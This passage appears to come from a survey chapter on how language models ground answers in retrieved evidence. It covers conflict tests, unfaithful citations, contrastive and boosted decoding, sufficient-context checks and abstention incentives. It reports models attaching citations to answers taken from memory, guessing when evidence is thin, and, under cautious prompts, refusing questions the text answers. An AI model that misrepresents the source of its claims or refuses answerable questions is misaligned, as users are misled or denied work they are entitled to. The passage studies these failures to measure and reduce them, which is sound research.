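Later conflict tests use passages and questions instead of repeated sentences. ClashEval tests conflicts between a model's knowledge and outside evidence, and FaithEval also includes evidence that is inconsistent or doesn't answer the question. The later *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests many more models, 39 from seven families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Each was told to answer only from the context. One part of the test has 791 questions, each with an original passage and a version in which the answer is false. The table gives results for four of the models, counting an answer as correct if it matches the one in the passage.

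| Model | Correct, original passage | Correct, altered passage | Abstained, altered passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.5% | 29.6% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.4% | 34.5% | 13.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.5% | 42.1% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, no reasoning | 88.4% | 47.4% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, with reasoning | 89.6% | 54.2% | 4.1% |

The model in the last row scored highest on the altered passages. A test with only the original passages would make every model in the table look well grounded, but each failed to give the altered passage's answer to nearly half or more of the questions, despite the instruction.

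When a model answers wrongly after a fact in a passage has been changed, it may be relying on memory, but it may also have misread the passage or found the unfamiliar combination of facts harder to reason about. *MemoReason* (2026) tested models on questions about factual documents and matching questions about fictitious ones. Models were more likely to get only the factual version right than only the fictitious one, but this could be because familiar names make a document easier to follow. A fall in accuracy after a fact has changed is therefore weaker evidence of parametric knowledge than an answer that repeats the original fact.

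Models tend to follow evidence on subjects they have learned little about. Lee and colleagues found better grounding when the evidence came from less popular Wikipedia pages. Models are less likely to follow evidence when the false answer resembles the true one. In the "Redefine" test, Pythia 6.9B gave the true word in almost 45% of cases when the two words had very similar meanings, compared with 30% overall. Training also has a large effect, as CANOE's gains on FaithEval showed.

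Artificial conflicts may exaggerate how often models resist evidence. Hagström and colleagues collected 1,329 claims from fact-checking websites and retrieved real web pages about them, producing 5,490 claim-evidence pairs. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B to judge the claims with and without the evidence. On two artificial datasets, evidence against a claim often pushed the models' judgment in the wrong direction. This rarely happened with the real pages, although real evidence in favor of a claim moved the models less than artificial evidence did. No single feature of a page, such as its length or its similarity to the claim, predicted well whether the models would follow the page.

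Hagström and colleagues describe knowledge conflicts as rare in retrieved text, but in their data Llama's initial judgment conflicted with 58.1% of the real evidence that supported a claim. The figure was 97.4% for the artificial CounterFact dataset, from which Ortu and colleagues took their facts. Claims on fact-checking sites are probably more contested than everyday questions, so the rate in ordinary use may be lower. Half of the evidence automatically retrieved from real pages took no clear position or was not enough to settle the claim, a problem that artificial tests leave out.

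### Whether resisting false evidence is an error

When a tester alters the evidence so that it is false, a model cannot be both faithful to that evidence and factually correct. Which matters more depends on the task.

An employee who asks what delivery date a contract specifies needs the date in the contract, even if it is a typing error. But someone who asks when Thierry Henry was born wants the true year, and a model that repeats a misprint misleads them. Zhang and colleagues instruct the model to use only the context, so in their test a model that answers from memory instead fails, even if its memory is accurate.

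Without such an instruction, the model has to determine whether a surprising fact is an error or an update, and a single passage often isn't enough to tell. To a model trained before an election, an accurate article that names the new president can look just like a false one. Lewis and colleagues' test with world leaders shows the drawback of resisting surprising passages, because a system with a current copy of Wikipedia can name the new leaders only if the passages override its weights. But a model that follows passages more readily is also easier to mislead with a planted page.

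Dotsinski and colleagues also raise this trade-off for the attention heads. Stronger copying might suit a system that works from trusted documents, while weaker copying might protect one that reads unknown websites. A model could also report the disagreement, for example by answering that the passage gives 1979 but that Henry's birth year is usually given as 1977. That answer is useful for most purposes, but a test that accepts only one year may mark it wrong, so a fair conflict test needs a separate category for such answers.

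### The same question with and without the answer

Removing a fact from the evidence tests whether a model depends on it, without making the evidence false. Zhang and colleagues paired each question with two nearly identical contexts, one containing the key information and one in which they had removed, replaced or blurred it. A faithful model answers when given the first and abstains when given the second. A correct answer without the key information shows that the model doesn't need the evidence, which they call "internal knowledge leakage". All 39 models showed some leakage, and in most model families the larger models showed more.

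Earlier benchmarks mostly used different questions to test answering and abstaining. Separate scores can hide how often a model answers a question correctly with the key information but fails to abstain without it, or the reverse. Across the whole benchmark, Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning answered 81.4% of questions correctly when it had the key information and abstained on 43.4% when it did not, but it did both for only 33.8% of questions. The best model, Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning, did both for 64.4%.

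Pairing also matters in training. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on a mixture of questions that need several facts, always with enough evidence, and questions that need one fact, always without enough. The model partly learned to recognize the type of question instead of checking the evidence, and it abstained on 61.7% of the single-fact questions even when the answer was in the context. When trained with the pattern reversed, it abstained on 95.6% of the several-fact questions. Researchers who test such a model on the mixture it was trained on could mistake this shortcut for grounding. After training on every question both with and without enough evidence, the share of several-fact pairs on which the model succeeded rose from 30.0% to 61.0%.

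### Citations that do not show where an answer came from

Many systems now cite a source for each claim, but the model may not have used that source, even though readers assume it did. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the claim, and faithful if the model relied on the document. A model can form an answer from its parametric knowledge and then attach whichever passage seems to fit, which they call post-rationalization. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

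The replacement test can reveal citations attached to claims that came from the model's memory. *Cited but Unused* (2026) changed a value in every passage that contained it, then checked which value the model stated and whether it added a citation. Most claims followed the altered passages. With Qwen2.5-7B, only 35 of 425 claims came from memory, but all 35 had citations, compared with 96% of the claims that came from the passages. Across the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, between 89% and 100% of the claims from memory had citations, so a citation gave almost no information about where a claim came from.

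None of those citations could support its claim, because the passages now contained a different value. With the original passages, the same citations would probably have looked correct. A reader who checks a correct but unfaithful citation still finds support for the claim, which may be all they need. Unfaithful citations are a bigger concern for the operator, because the model may keep giving the old answer after the document changes and cite the new version for it.

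Rewarding correct answers does not seem to solve this. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) compared an instruction-trained model with three search agents trained from it by reinforcement learning on answer accuracy. On questions based on Wikipedia, roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful. This is much lower than the 57% in the earlier experiment, but that figure was a maximum, and Khan and Bhuyan added a control to the method. The search agents attached citations after the fact about as often as the original model, and one did so slightly more often. This kind of training rewards a remembered answer as much as one found in a document.

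## Steering word choice towards the evidence

When a model relies too little on its evidence, a developer can change the decoding, the procedure that uses the model's probabilities to pick each token, without changing the weights. Common decoding settings only control how random the choice is. Newer methods adjust the probabilities to favour tokens that the evidence supports.

### Greedy choice, temperature and nucleus sampling

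Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called the temperature, $T$, controls how random the choice is. If $z_y$ is the model's score for token $y$, then

$$p(y)=\frac{\exp(z_y/T)}{\sum_{y'}\exp(z_{y'}/T)}$$

Suppose the prompt contains a passage about Thierry Henry, and the model gives "1977" a score of 2 and "1931" a score of 1. If we ignore all other tokens, "1977" has a probability of 0.73 at temperature $T=1$. This rises to 0.88 at $T=0.5$ and falls to 0.67 at $T=1.4$.

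Nucleus sampling picks the next token from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen level, such as 0.9. This prevents very odd choices, but the set can easily include a plausible wrong year.

None of these settings changes which token ranks first. If a false year from the model's parametric knowledge ranks first, ahead of the year in the passage, a lower temperature makes the false year even more likely.

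Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, measured how much temperature matters for six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered questions from a passage, usually in a few words. Lowering the temperature from 0.6 or 0.7 to 0.3 raised the average score by only 0.2 points, whether or not the passage contradicted common knowledge. Greedy decoding, which they tried on two of the models, scored within a point of sampling.

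High temperatures probably do more harm. Choi, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *KCTS*, deliberately generated unsupported text at a temperature of 1.4 to train a classifier. An automatic score of how well the evidence supported the text fell from 0.95 to 0.63 for dialogue and from 0.88 to 0.36 for summaries. But they also swapped the evidence for another text, so temperature may account for only part of the fall.

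### Context-aware decoding

Context-aware decoding, or CAD, takes the comparison that tests whether a word depends on the evidence and uses it to choose words. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model twice for every token, once with the evidence $E$ and once without it, and combine the two scores:

$$z'_y=(1+a)\,z_y(q,E)-a\,z_y(q)$$

Here $q$ is the question plus the text generated so far, and $a$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Setting $a=0$ gives ordinary decoding.

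In the example, "1977" scores 2 and "1931" scores 1 with the passage. Suppose that without it they score 0.5 and 2, because the model has learned the wrong year. At $a=1$ the new scores are

$$z'_{1977}=2\times2-0.5=3.5\qquad z'_{1931}=2\times1-2=0$$

The probability of "1977" rises from 0.73 to 0.97.

Shi and colleagues tested CAD on news summaries with $a=0.5$ and on questions with $a=1$. When LLaMA-30B summarized CNN and Daily Mail articles, CAD raised its score on FactKB, an automatic measure of factual consistency, from 76.8 to 87.8. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions with the original passages and on NQ-Swap, a version in which another name replaces the answer in the passage.

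| Model | NQ-Swap, ordinary | NQ-Swap, CAD | Original, ordinary | Original, CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 20B | 16.1 | 36.8 | 22.8 | 32.1 |
| LLaMA-30B | 9.6 | 37.7 | 23.8 | 34.0 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 73.0 | 77.1 | 85.5 | 82.5 |

CAD greatly helped GPT-Neo and LLaMA, which had only been pretrained. Flan-T5 had also been trained to follow instructions, and its training included Natural Questions. It did far better on NQ-Swap with ordinary decoding than the other two did with CAD, and CAD slightly lowered its score on the original passages.

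### When the passage is wrong or adds little

CAD amplifies any change the passage makes, even when the passage is wrong. The table gives four cases, all with $a=1$. The "lead" is the score of "1977", the true year, minus the score of "1931".

| Case | Lead with passage | Lead without passage | Probability of "1977", ordinary | With CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage right, memory wrong | 1 | −1.5 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
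| Passage wrong, model follows it | −1 | 1.5 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Passage wrong, model resists it | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Passage and memory both right | 2 | 3.5 | 0.88 | 0.62 |

If the passage contains a misprint and the model already follows it, CAD makes the error almost certain. CAD can also create an error, as in the third case, where ordinary decoding favours the true year but CAD favours the misprinted one.

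The last case can arise when a passage gives the right year but mentions other years too. The model already gives the right year a very high probability, so the passage can only reduce that year's lead over the others, and CAD then exaggerates the reduction. Lee and colleagues found errors of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B. When asked who plays Zoey in the film *I Love You, Man*, the model correctly answered "Rashida Jones" with ordinary sampling but gave the character's name with CAD.

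Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, prove that no fixed strength suits every case. If $\ell_E$ is the lead with the evidence and $\ell_0$ the lead without it, the adjusted lead is

$$\ell=(1-\tau)\,\ell_0+\tau\,\ell_E,\qquad \tau=1+a$$

With $\tau$ between 0 and 1, the result lies between the two original leads. CAD uses a $\tau$ above 1, which pushes the result past the lead with the evidence, with no upper limit. This can also distort length, because amplifying a small change in the score of the token that ends a reply can make the reply stop too soon or run on.

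### Adjusting the strength at each step

Later methods vary the adjustment from token to token. AdaCAD, as *CoCoA* (2025) describes it, sets $a$ to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the probabilities with and without the evidence. This divergence ranges from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for completely different ones.

In the first case in the table above, the divergence is about 0.23, so AdaCAD raises the probability of "1977" from 0.73 to only 0.83. In the last case, the divergence is about 0.02, and the probability stays at 0.88. AdaCAD therefore does less harm when the passage and the model agree, but it corrects less when they disagree. It still pushes the model towards a false passage, because the divergence doesn't show whether the passage or the model is right.

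Two other methods are also selective. COIECD treats tokens differently when the passage and the model seem to conflict on them. No-Worse CAD, which Tao and Agrawal (2026) introduce in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, ignores the passage for a token if the passage changes the probabilities little and the model is confident without it. Otherwise it uses the ordinary probabilities with the passage, unless the model is unsure, in which case it uses a contrast like CAD's. It used this contrast for 1% to 2% of tokens.

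CAD removes the passage, which also changes the instruction that refers to it. Lee and colleagues' method, factorized contrastive decoding (FCD), instead compares the model's predictions separately with those from two other prompts. One tells the model to ignore the passage, and the other replaces the passage with one for a different question. In their tests, replacing the passage changed the predictions much more than reversing the instruction did. Reversing the instruction mattered mainly when the passage contradicted the model's memory, so FCD can give the instruction comparison more weight without much harm in other cases.

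The comparison of the methods used the same six models, with one strength for all of them. The scores combine accuracy on multiple-choice questions with word overlap on short answers.

| Decoding | Passages that contradict common knowledge | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| CAD | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| AdaCAD | 63.4 | 74.8 |
| COIECD | 68.0 | 72.8 |
| No-Worse CAD | 60.6 | 74.8 |
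| FCD | 67.4 | 75.5 |

On ordinary passages, CAD wrongly answered 7.1% of the questions that ordinary sampling got right, compared with 3.7% for FCD. FCD was the only method in the table with a clear gain on both kinds of passage, though its gain on ordinary ones was less than one point.

A higher score on contradicting passages means that the model repeated the passage's false answer more often. Jiang and colleagues also tested whether models could give the true answer despite a false passage, using facts that each model already knew. Their method compares the model's highest probability with and without the passage. If the passage makes the model more confident, the method amplifies the passage's effect. Otherwise, it mixes the two sets of probabilities. The method raised the share of true answers from below 6% to between 16% and 33%. Most answers were still wrong, perhaps because a clearly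 written false passage also makes a model confident.

### Searching ahead with KCTS

CAD scores only the next token, but a harmless word can lead to an unsupported claim. Choi and colleagues' method, KCTS, searches possible continuations before choosing each word.

Choi and colleagues use a classifier that estimates, at any point in a reply, whether the text so far is supported. They trained it on replies in which each token is labelled 1 if it comes before the first unsupported token and 0 otherwise, so the classifier does not learn to penalise the harmless words before an error.

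For each new token, KCTS builds a tree of continuations. Starting from the current text, it repeatedly moves to the token $i$ with the highest value of

$$\bar V_i+c\,P_i\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n_i}$$

Here $\bar V_i$ is the average support score of the continuations tried through that token, $P_i$ is the language model's probability for it, $n_i$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $N$ is the number of times the search has reached the token before it. The constant $c$, set to 3, controls how readily the search tries new paths. At the end of a path, the model proposes 50 further tokens, the classifier scores the text, and the search updates the averages along the path. After 50 rounds, KCTS writes whichever next token it has tried most often and starts again.

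Choi and colleagues applied KCTS to Flan-T5-XL, a model with 3 billion parameters, on *Wizard of Wikipedia* topics absent from the training data. They gave the model the sentence that the human wizard had used. Human raters scored 100 replies on a scale from 1 to 3.

| System | Knowledge F1 | Support, automatic score | Support, rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL with an instruction | 34.5 | 75.7 | 1.95 |
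| Flan-T5-XL with KCTS | 56.1 | 91.8 | 2.37 |
| Flan-T5-XL fine-tuned on the dataset | 39.9 | 95.2 | not rated |
| ChatGPT with an instruction | 49.4 | 96.2 | 2.62 |

KCTS clearly improved Flan-T5-XL, but ChatGPT did better with only an instruction to use the supplied knowledge. On 50 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, KCTS raised the human rating of how well the articles supported the summaries from 2.60 to 2.97, close to ChatGPT's 2.93, but ChatGPT's summaries were more complete. Two of the three raters had worked on KCTS.

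The classifier also misses errors. In one conversation, the evidence covered the sanitary processing of fish protein powder, and the user wanted to know how the powder tasted. KCTS generated a reply that it tasted good, although the evidence did not mention taste.

The search is very slow because, at 50 rounds per token, a 32-token reply takes 1,600 runs each of the language model and the classifier. Using KCTS for only the first 16 tokens halves the number of runs and still gave an automatic support score of 90.0. A simpler version, which uses the classifier to reweight the 50 most probable tokens without looking ahead, scored 87.9.

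### Boosting words from the passage

Context-Fidelity Boosting, which Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, raises the score of every token that occurs in the passage:

$$z'_y=z_y+\Delta_y\quad\text{if } y \text{ occurs in the passage}$$

A model can be steered towards the evidence by boosting the scores of tokens that appear in the evidence passage and leaving other tokens' scores unchanged. The simplest version boosts all the passage's tokens by the same fixed amount. If "1977" is in the passage and "1931" is not, a boost of 1 raises the probability of "1977" from 0.73 to 0.88. Another version makes the boost larger when the passage changes the model's predictions more. The most elaborate version also gives larger boosts to tokens that receive more attention from the model or are closer in meaning to the rest of the passage.

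A fixed boost makes names from outside the passage less likely, but it doesn't prevent the model from stating a false relation between names in the passage. In the earlier *X-Men 2* example, it would boost the names Bryan Singer and Patrick Stewart equally.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B. XSum is a set of one-sentence news summaries, and NQ-Synth is a set of questions paired with passages that agree with what the model learned in training.

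| Decoding | XSum (FactKB) | NQ-Synth (accuracy) | NQ-Swap (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | 45.8 | 66.8% | 58.5% |
| AdaCAD | 42.8 | 48.4% | 86.5% |
| Fixed boost | 66.3 | 73.1% | 34.9% |
| Boost weighted by token | 55.3 | 73.4% | 32.4% |

Boosting did well on summaries and on passages that agreed with the model, but badly on passages that contradicted it. It raises the scores of the passage's words without lowering the score of a remembered answer, so the model can still choose an answer it remembers strongly. Three annotators rated the weighted version's outputs 4.31 out of 5 for faithfulness, against 4.03 for AdaCAD and 3.82 for CAD. The main comparisons do not include ordinary decoding, so they don't measure how much boosting improves on it.

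### Comparison with a plain instruction

A developer can also tell the model to use only the passage. Lee and colleagues already told the model to answer from the passage in their standard prompt. Their stricter prompt added that it should follow the passage even if the passage contradicts the model's prior knowledge. This raised the NQ-Swap score from 56.9 to 60.3 and the FaithEval score from 63.6 to 64.8. FCD with the standard prompt scored higher, at 64.9 and 70.0, and FCD with the stricter prompt scored 66.8 and 72.1.

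On a wider mix of questions, the advantage over an instruction is smaller than it first appears. Tao and Agrawal compared methods on ten sets of questions, and their prompt told the model to answer "using only the references above". They scored each answer by exact match with the expected wording, and again by having GPT-4o-mini judge its meaning. These are the averages over the ten sets:

| | Llama 3.1 8B, exact match | Llama 3.1 8B, meaning | Llama 3.1 70B, exact match | Llama 3.1 70B, meaning |
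|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 45.9 | 73.4 | 47.9 | 74.7 |
| CAD | 44.0 | 65.7 | 41.0 | 61.2 |
| AdaCAD | 52.4 | 73.6 | 57.9 | 76.9 |
| No-Worse CAD | 59.4 | 74.6 | 62.4 | 78.6 |

No-Worse CAD beats the instruction by about 14 points on both models when answers are scored by exact match, but by only 1.2 points on the smaller model and 3.9 on the larger one when they are scored by meaning. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from wording closer to what the test expected. CAD did worse than the instruction on both measures, although it raised the 70B model's score by meaning on NQ-Swap from 64.8 to 71.0.

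A strict instruction is therefore the sensible first step. Changing the decoding is worth trying if the model still gives remembered answers and the operator trusts the documents. No-Worse CAD suits an operator who mainly wants true answers, because it lets the model answer from its weights when the passage seems to add little.

### Access, speed and newer models

Except for the instruction, all these methods need some access to the model's token scores.

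| Method | What it needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Strict instruction | The prompt | A few extra tokens |
| CAD, AdaCAD | Token scores with and without the evidence | Two model runs per token |
| FCD | Token scores for three prompts | 3.1 times the generation time |
| KCTS | Token scores and a trained classifier | 50 search rounds per token |
| Fixed boost | A way to add to token scores | 1.4 seconds per news summary |
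| Boost weighted by token | Token scores, attention weights and token vectors | 10.4 seconds per news summary |

*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) likewise reports that CAD takes twice as much computation as ordinary decoding. No-Worse CAD takes about as long as the methods it builds on because, like them, it runs the model with and without the passage.

Companies that offer models through an API often withhold the full token scores, so Tao and Agrawal could not run any of these decoding methods on GPT-5.2. Choi and colleagues had partly worked around this problem for GPT-3.5, whose API returned at most five token probabilities but let users raise the scores of chosen tokens. They used GPT-2 XL, which shares much of its vocabulary with GPT-3.5, to generate candidate tokens, and the classifier to select which ones to favour. On 100 conversations, combining this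 method with a reweighting of GPT-3.5's own top tokens raised Knowledge F1 only from 25.8 to 27.9, and the system had to call the API once for every token.

The evidence on newer models comes mostly from open ones that are well behind the strongest current systems. On Qwen3-32B, CAD raised Lee and colleagues' score on contradicting passages from 62.2 to 72.0 but lowered the score on ordinary passages from 82.3 to 76.7. FCD raised the score on contradicting passages to 70.3 and lowered the score on ordinary passages to 80.1, so its earlier small gain on ordinary passages did not carry over to this larger model. Lee and colleagues switched off Qwen3's reasoning, so they did not test the effect of altering every token in a long chain of reasoning.

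## Deciding when the evidence is too thin to answer

A retriever might rank a passage listing Thierry Henry's clubs first for the question "When was Thierry Henry born?" The passage is relevant but doesn't contain his birth year, so a model with only this passage has to rely on its parametric knowledge or guess. Making the model follow the passage more closely won't help. The system should search again or abstain, which requires distinguishing sufficient evidence from evidence that is only relevant.

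### Testing whether the evidence is sufficient

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treat evidence as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. Unlike an entailment test, which checks a particular answer, this test needs only the question and the evidence, so a system can run it before writing an answer. The test does not check whether the evidence is true, so a passage with a misprinted birth year counts as sufficient even though the answer it supports is false.

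Evidence can also come close to answering a question without settling it. Knowing only that Ali lives in Paris is not enough to tell which country Ali lives in, because Texas also has a Paris. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the evidence sufficient.

Joren and colleagues had people label 115 pairs of questions and contexts by whether the context was sufficient to answer the question, without using the correct answers. They made the set hard on purpose, and many of the insufficient contexts mention the person or thing in the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the human labels 93.0% of the time when its prompt included one worked example, and 87.0% without the example. Searching the context for the correct answer matched the labels 80.9% of the time, but a live system can't use this method because it doesn't have the correct answer. With so few pairs, the 93.0% has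 a margin of error of about five points.

### What models do with too little evidence

People had labelled 63 of the 115 contexts sufficient and 52 insufficient. Five models from 2024 answered the questions as follows:

| Model | Wrong, sufficient evidence | Abstained, sufficient evidence | Wrong, insufficient evidence | Abstained, insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 1.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
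| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 4.8% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 11.1% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 4.8% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 3.2% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

When the evidence was insufficient, every model abstained at least half the time but still answered between 15% and 40% of the questions incorrectly. The remaining answers were correct, including 23.1% of GPT-4o's answers to these questions. The models also made errors when the evidence was sufficient, and better retrieval cannot prevent those mistakes.

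Correct answers without enough evidence were more common on three larger sets of questions, which Gemini labelled. The strongest models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions that lacked enough evidence. Often they had learned the answer in training, or the one fact that the context left out. On some questions, such as whether the United States will have a total eclipse this year, a guess also has an even chance of being right. Such answers are factual but not faithful to the context, so whether they count as successes depends on the task. A system that must answer only from a contract, for example, should have abstained.

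Adding evidence also made models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. This is partly desirable because the retrieved text often contained the answer. But Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. The second figure covers only questions with insufficient context, which may have been harder, so the context may not account for the whole increase. They suggest that the increase happens because any context makes a model more confident, which fits the earlier finding that distracting passages lead to wrong answers.

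### Answering selectively

A system that abstained whenever the evidence was insufficient would also withhold the answers that models get right without it. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of whether its answer was right. For open models, they sampled 20 answers to each question and asked the model five times whether the answer was correct. For models available only through an API, they used a single prompt to request the two most likely answers and a probability for each. A logistic regression combined the two signals into one score, and the system abstained if the score was below a threshold. An operator can raise the threshold for medical questions and lower it for casual ones.

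Adding the sufficiency label to the model's confidence raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2% to 10% in the better cases, compared with using confidence alone to answer the same share of questions. The gain was over 10% for Gemma on HotpotQA when the system answered only the questions it scored highest, and over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of the questions. Gemma gained nothing on MuSiQue, a set of questions that need several facts. It answered only 18.4% of those correctly overall, and its confidence already predicted most of the errors.

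Training a model to abstain proved harder. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions, replacing the answers to 400 that had insufficient evidence with "I don't know". After training, abstentions on MuSiQue fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. The 400 refusals were not enough to offset the other 1,600 examples, which had taught the model always to answer. Zhang and colleagues found that training on more examples of answering led to more unsupported answers, and training on more examples of abstaining led to more needless refusals.

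### Why guessing pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, takes away $k$ points for a wrong one and gives 0 for abstaining. A model whose answer has a probability $p$ of being right should answer only if its expected score is above zero:

$$p-(1-p)k>0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{k}{1+k}$$

With $k=1$, answering is better than abstaining when the answer has a probability above 0.5 of being right, and with $k=3$ the threshold is 0.75. With $k=0$, answering is always better, however unlikely the answer is to be right.

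Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because most tests set $k=0$. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including tests of science, mathematics and programming, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but under its grading instructions, "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

The results from Joren and colleagues show how much the penalty can matter. Counting all 115 questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 58 right answers and 30 wrong ones, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash gave 53 right and 21 wrong:

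| Penalty for a wrong answer | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 | 53 |
| 1 | 28 | 32 |
| 3 | −32 | −10 |

Pro is more accurate, but Flash scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one. At a penalty of 3, both would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give a similar case from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that models answer without supplied evidence. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than GPT-5-mini's, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

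One proposal is to state the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it isn't. Researchers tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, along with a simple method for reducing errors. Each model answered twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the method reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the reward for abstaining, the method raised all four models' scores at every setting.

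Even with the rule stated, the models were not cautious enough. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but Kalai and colleagues found that without the double check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had never answered.

### Objections to the incentive argument

Those negative scores point to a weakness in the remedy, which is that the threshold $k/(1+k)$ helps only if a model can estimate $p$ accurately. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes models as systematically overestimating how likely they are to be right. It also traces some guessing to the human ratings that many developers use to train models. Raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, and new benchmark rules would not change that preference.

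Models facing the same incentive can also differ in how much they guess. GPT-5-mini abstained often and o4-mini hardly ever did, although the same company made both and they faced the same kinds of benchmark. Developers can evidently train models to abstain even while leaderboards reward guessing. The 2026 experiment shows that a different scoring rule would favour a more careful method, but not that companies would train their models differently if leaderboards adopted the rule.

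A single penalty is also crude. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a made-up acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift, and that a long answer can contain several errors or express doubt about one detail. Some wrong answers come from misreading a passage that contains the answer rather than from guessing, and in those cases there may be no sign that the model should abstain.

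### When cautious instructions cause refusals

Many developers tell the model not to invent anything. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, tested how well this works with very long texts. They inserted invented facts into Balzac's *La Comédie Humaine*, shortened to fit each model's context window, and asked 30 questions at a time. The ordinary prompt told the model to give the most logical answer it could infer from the story. The cautious prompt also told it to answer "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the information was missing, and ended with "Don't make it up."

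The table gives averages over all text lengths and positions of the facts. The faithfulness score measures how well a model avoided inventing answers that the text did not contain.

| Model | Facts found, ordinary prompt | Facts found, cautious prompt | Faithfulness, ordinary prompt | Faithfulness, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.4% | 98.0% | 86.5% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.4% | 90.3% | 74.1% | 89.8% |
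| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 78.8% | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.4% | 98.7% | 86.7% | 91.2% |

A cautious prompt raised GPT-5-mini's faithfulness score by almost 16 points, partly because the model refused questions that the text did answer. When the context window was full, its faithfulness rose from 73% to 90%, but the share of facts it found fell from 89% to 72%. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this effect "faithfulness masking", since a model that refused every question would score 100% for faithfulness. Rewarding a model for supported sentences can hide refusals in the same way.

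The effect was large in only one of the four models. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 4.5 points in faithfulness and lost less than one point on facts found, while the instruction made almost no difference to Gemini or Claude. A cautious prompt is therefore worth trying, but a developer has to test it on answerable questions too.

### Questions about things that do not exist

Testing abstention with real documents is hard because someone has to check that the answer is missing. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, avoids this with a benchmark called RIKER. A program fills a database with invented people, properties and contracts, then uses templates to write leases, sales reports and staff evaluations from it. The database is the answer key, so the test needs no human annotators or judge model.

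Some RIKER questions are about people or companies that appear in none of the documents. The program takes their names from the unused part of the same list, so they look as plausible as the real ones, and any specific answer must be an invention. Others ask for a missing detail, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. In one test, ten open models answered equal numbers of these questions and of questions whose answers were in a single document. Four of the results were:

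| Model | Correct when the answer exists | Invented an answer when none exists |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 96.7% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 92.7% | 15.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.3% | 38.8% |

GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 were almost equally good at finding facts, but DeepSeek-V3.1 invented answers eight times as often. A test with only answerable questions would not have revealed this difference.

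Models invented information more often when given longer inputs. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) tested 35 open models and found that the lowest rate of invention was 1.19% with 32,000 tokens of documents. The lowest rate nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens, and every model tested at 200,000 exceeded 10%. Only 11 models were tested at that length, and GLM-4.5 was not among them, so the last increase may overstate the effect of length. Most models invented less at higher temperatures, although a temperature of zero gave the best overall accuracy in about 60% of cases.

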